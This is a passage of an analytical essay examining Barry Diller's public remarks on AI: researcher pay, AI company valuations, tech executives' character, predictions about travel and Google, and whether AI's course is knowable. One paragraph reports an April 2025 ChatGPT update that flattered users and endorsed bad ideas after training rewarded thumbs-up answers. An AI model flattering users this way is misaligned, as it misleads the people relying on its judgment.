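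Still, he had become less certain but had not changed his mind. Brennan had asked him about jobs and Kawasaki about the future of entertainment, and he could believe without contradiction that writers will keep working and that machines will compete with them. At the Upfront Summit in February 2026, he reportedly doubted that AI would replace full-length storytelling, which is closer to his original position. Only the undated teaser about Hollywood not needing anyone suggests a reversal, and it is too little evidence to establish one.

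## AI companies, their leaders and the unknown

Diller told Kawasaki in 2025 that "we're in such unknown territory with AI" while explaining why he distrusted the enormous pay packages offered to AI researchers. The conversation later turned to the character of people in technology. Diller has since said much the same about the prices of AI companies and about what the technology will do to the world.

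### Paying for AI researchers

Diller brought up AI pay himself while explaining how he hires. He takes people early in their careers, gives them jobs they aren't qualified for and promotes the ones who cope. He thinks employers can learn little from résumés and interviews about how a person will work inside a company, and that a company has failed if it must look outside for its chief executive. So he was "very skeptical" of AI pay packages, which he said were "in the multiple billions of dollars", though he conceded that they wouldn't all fail. When Kawasaki asked whether Mark Zuckerberg was building the New York Yankees of AI with his offers of $100 million, Diller replied "Good luck" and said that if he owned the researchers, he would sell them to Zuckerberg "and pocket the money".

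Diller's career supports only half of this rule. Graham Bensinger's *Barry Diller*, a page of clips from a long interview published in March 2026, describes how he proposed made-for-television movies at 24 and became chairman of Paramount at 32. He was unproven in film, and his first two years went so badly that he told his boss, Charlie Bluhdorn, to fire him. But Paramount had hired him from a television network, which by his own standard was a failure by Paramount.

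The rule also suits executives better than AI researchers. A young television executive can learn from a few cheap flops, while training a leading AI model is very expensive and few people have done it. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who finds a way to do the same work with 2 percent less saves it $200 million in that year, twice the sum Kawasaki mentioned. Diller's doubts are more persuasive about teams, because hiring several stars doesn't ensure they will work well together or stay.

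### The prices of AI companies

According to Upfront Ventures, Diller said at the Upfront Summit in February 2026 that AI companies raising $80 billion to $100 billion at a time were "off any rational chart", and that there wasn't enough revenue to justify their valuations.

Figures from other speakers at the conference illustrate his objection. Sierra, which makes AI agents that deal with companies' customers, had annual revenue of $150 million and a valuation of $10 billion, or about 67 times its revenue. Shopify, an established company that makes software for online shops, was worth $165 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion, or about 14 times. If Sierra's revenue grew tenfold and its valuation stayed the same, the ratio would fall below seven. Investors are paying for that growth, but they can't tell from today's revenue whether it will happen.

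Diller distrusts growth forecasts. He told Kawasaki that no projections "are worth the paper they're not written on", and Farnam Street's *Barry Diller*, the page for another podcast interview, quotes him as saying that data can show what has happened but not what will. That is a good reason not to buy shares in an AI company, but a weak basis for calling them overpriced, because that also requires a forecast. The investor Thomas Laffont, who had just led a $30 billion funding round for the AI company Anthropic, told the same conference that nobody could have predicted how widely programmers would adopt its tool Claude Code. That unexpected adoption benefited the investors who had paid the high price.

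### "Ruthlessly pragmatic"

Diller, who has worked for about thirty years in entertainment and about thirty in technology, told Kawasaki that people in entertainment rank higher "on a moral spectrum". He called technology "ruthlessly pragmatic", a colder business with less emotion and empathy. Kawasaki asked whether Peter Thiel, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were therefore worse than two entertainment bosses of the 1980s, Fox's owner Marvin Davis and Martin Davis, the head of Paramount's parent company. Diller said no. He called the two Davises "rats" but said they were a tiny minority in entertainment, and that he didn't mean technology people lacked character.

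Diller began that answer by ranking people and ended by describing an atmosphere, which could come from the work. A film producer spends months persuading directors and actors, while a software company can serve a hundred million customers without meeting any of them. He was also discussing three decades of internet business, so the remark applies to AI companies only by extension. His own stories don't make the entertainment business look especially good either. In the clips on Graham Bensinger's page, he calls George Lucas a "sanctimonious hypocrite" for going back on the terms for sequels to *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and says that Fox recruited him "fraudulently" when it was nearly bankrupt.

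Diller admires some of the technology industry's hard bargaining. He considers Bill Gates, whose company was on the other side of the Ticketmaster case, an "absolute genius" at business. He cited Microsoft's early agreement with IBM, which left Microsoft free to sell its software to other computer makers. Diller said he had talked with Gates several times about their old dispute.

He was similarly mild about the AI companies in 2023, when he was preparing to sue them. According to a CBS News transcript, he called Google and Microsoft the "two real leaders" in AI and said that they "too want to find a solution for publishers". He said a lawsuit would be "not antagonistic" but a way to establish that AI companies couldn't take publishers' material without a business model for the future. He saw a conflict of interests and did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Microsoft later signed a deal with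 his publisher and Google has not, so his generous view has held up better for Microsoft.

In the Bensinger interview, he made a similar excuse for technology executives, defending friends such as Jeff Bezos for aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Graham Bensinger summarizes the argument as economic survival, not moral failure, because a company that depends on government contracts won't get them if the government sees it as an enemy. Diller called this "unheard of in history", which is an exaggeration, since governments have often rewarded friends with contracts. His reasoning would equally excuse an AI company that released a model before testing it properly because a competitor was about to release one. If competition makes executives behave this way, replacing them with kinder people would change little, and only a rule that bound every company would help. Diller accepts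 that conclusion for copyright, where he wants to make AI companies pay regardless of their intentions.

Diller worries more about the power of these companies than about the people who run them. According to the description of Squawk Pod's *Barry Diller Breaks Down the Battle for Media's Future* (2025), a CNBC podcast episode from the week his memoir came out, he warned that technology giants now control the future of the media industry. His publishing company depends heavily on several of them, so he has seen their power up close.

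He also has friendly ties to the industry. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, showed him ChatGPT, and Diller told the Upfront audience that he "thought it was magic". Altman had joined Expedia's board in 2019. Expedia is also a customer of OpenAI, which says the travel company uses its software to identify images and present them correctly to people searching Expedia's sites. Diller has still attacked the way AI companies take published work, but these ties may help explain why he is gentler about individuals.

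### From "overhyped" to "the great unknown"

In 2023 Diller was already calling AI a revolution, though an overhyped one. He told CBS that the early consequences of a revolution can be "the Romanovs getting shot and Marie Antoinette losing her head", but he expected little to happen with AI for the first one to three years. The following year he told travel executives at Expedia's Explore 24 conference in Las Vegas that they were in the middle of "a really radical revolution" (PhocusWire, 2024).

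Diller discussed AI at another Explore conference with Rich Barton, Expedia's founder, who compared it to aliens who had just landed. Barton said people were asking whether any business or person would survive the invasion, although he was optimistic himself. According to the travel news site PhocusWire, Diller replied that AI was the next revolution and would have "truly unknown consequences".

At the Upfront Summit, Diller said, "We're all participating in the great unknown." According to Upfront Ventures, he thought the real disruption would come in the next three years. He had become more worried, but this forecast still fits the timetable he gave CBS, in which the quiet period ended in mid-2026.

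He also said at Upfront that "there were no real risks in the last revolution", presumably meaning the internet. This seems to conflict with his own account of how free copying damaged publishers and record companies. He was discussing valuations, so he may have meant risks to investors, but many of them lost everything when internet shares crashed in 2000. Around that time, Diller nearly bought the debt of Amazon, which was close to bankruptcy. The comparison makes more sense if he meant dangers to society, but then he needed to say what the dangers of AI are.

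His colleague Joey Levin was more specific in 2023, when he was IAC's chief executive. He told Smith that everyone wanted to talk about whether AI would take over the world and eliminate humans, but that losing the media to AI might prove "more profound than that sort of sci-fi fear". There is no sign that Diller shares this view. Taken literally, it is absurd, because the end of humanity would also be the end of the media. Levin may have meant that the danger to the media was more immediate, or that people who can't find reliable information will handle every other problem badly. The second reading is plausible because Smith reported that media executives were worried about "the very nature of online authority" as well as their revenue. Levin was also helping to organize the publishers' coalition, so he had a reason to make their problem sound as large as possible.

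### Guarantees about travel and Google

Diller thinks the consequences of AI are unknown, but he can be very sure about particular businesses. "One thing I guarantee you, travel cannot be disintermediated," he said at the Phocuswright Conference, a travel industry event, according to PhocusWire (2025). Disintermediation means cutting out the middleman. A chatbot can't replace the trip itself, but travelers don't necessarily need Expedia to book their hotels. Expedia grew by taking bookings that once went through high-street travel agents, so travel has already lost one set of middlemen in Diller's own time.

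Diller sounded less certain three months later at Upfront. He said that Expedia's advantage in AI was defensible for a while, then added, surely as a joke, "but in 10 years we'll all be in a simulation anyway, so who cares?"

He also told the Phocuswright audience that AI would end Google's monopoly in search. He wouldn't say how this would affect Google, a giant company with many other businesses. That caution was sensible, and the first prediction called for it too, because people may stop clicking on lists of links but keep using Google, which now answers many of their questions itself.

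### Does anyone know where AI is going?

The experience of the companies that build AI partly supports Diller's view that it is unknown territory. Their experience is better evidence than his own ignorance of AI, which doesn't show that specialists are ignorant too. He also believes that nobody can predict much about any creative business, so he would probably have called AI unknown territory whatever the engineers told him.

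Developers can predict some things about a model very well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, before it finished training GPT-4, it had forecast how accurately the model would guess the next piece of text. It extrapolated from smaller models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It could also predict GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems, but it said that some other abilities remained hard to forecast. A model's average error falls smoothly as the model gets bigger, but developers can't tell from that average which particular things it will learn to do.

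A model's behavior is harder to predict than its ability. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company's standard tests had shown no problems and users in a small trial had liked the new version, though some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It later blamed several training changes that had each looked helpful, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up.

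Developers do release models whose behavior surprises them, as Diller suggests. But OpenAI found a likely cause and quickly reversed the change, which required some understanding of its own system. Neither case is much evidence for or against his larger claim, because AI's effects on jobs, companies and governments also depend on how people decide to use it, which no test of a model can measure in advance.

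### What he leaves out

Diller has explained step by step how AI could ruin a publisher, but in his interviews with CBS and Kawasaki he doesn't describe how it might cause a catastrophe outside publishing or say how likely one is. The Upfront Ventures notes record that AI carries "real uncertainty", but give no example or probability.

His proposals are just as uneven. He has several for protecting copyright but had none when Brennan asked about limits on AI in a film studio. A publisher would naturally have thought hardest about publishing, but "the great unknown" is compatible with almost any policy. It could lead someone to conclude that governments should delay powerful models until someone understands them, or that companies should release them early, while they are still weak enough for mistakes to do little harm. To choose between the two, Diller would have to say what he thinks could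 go wrong and whether anyone could repair it.
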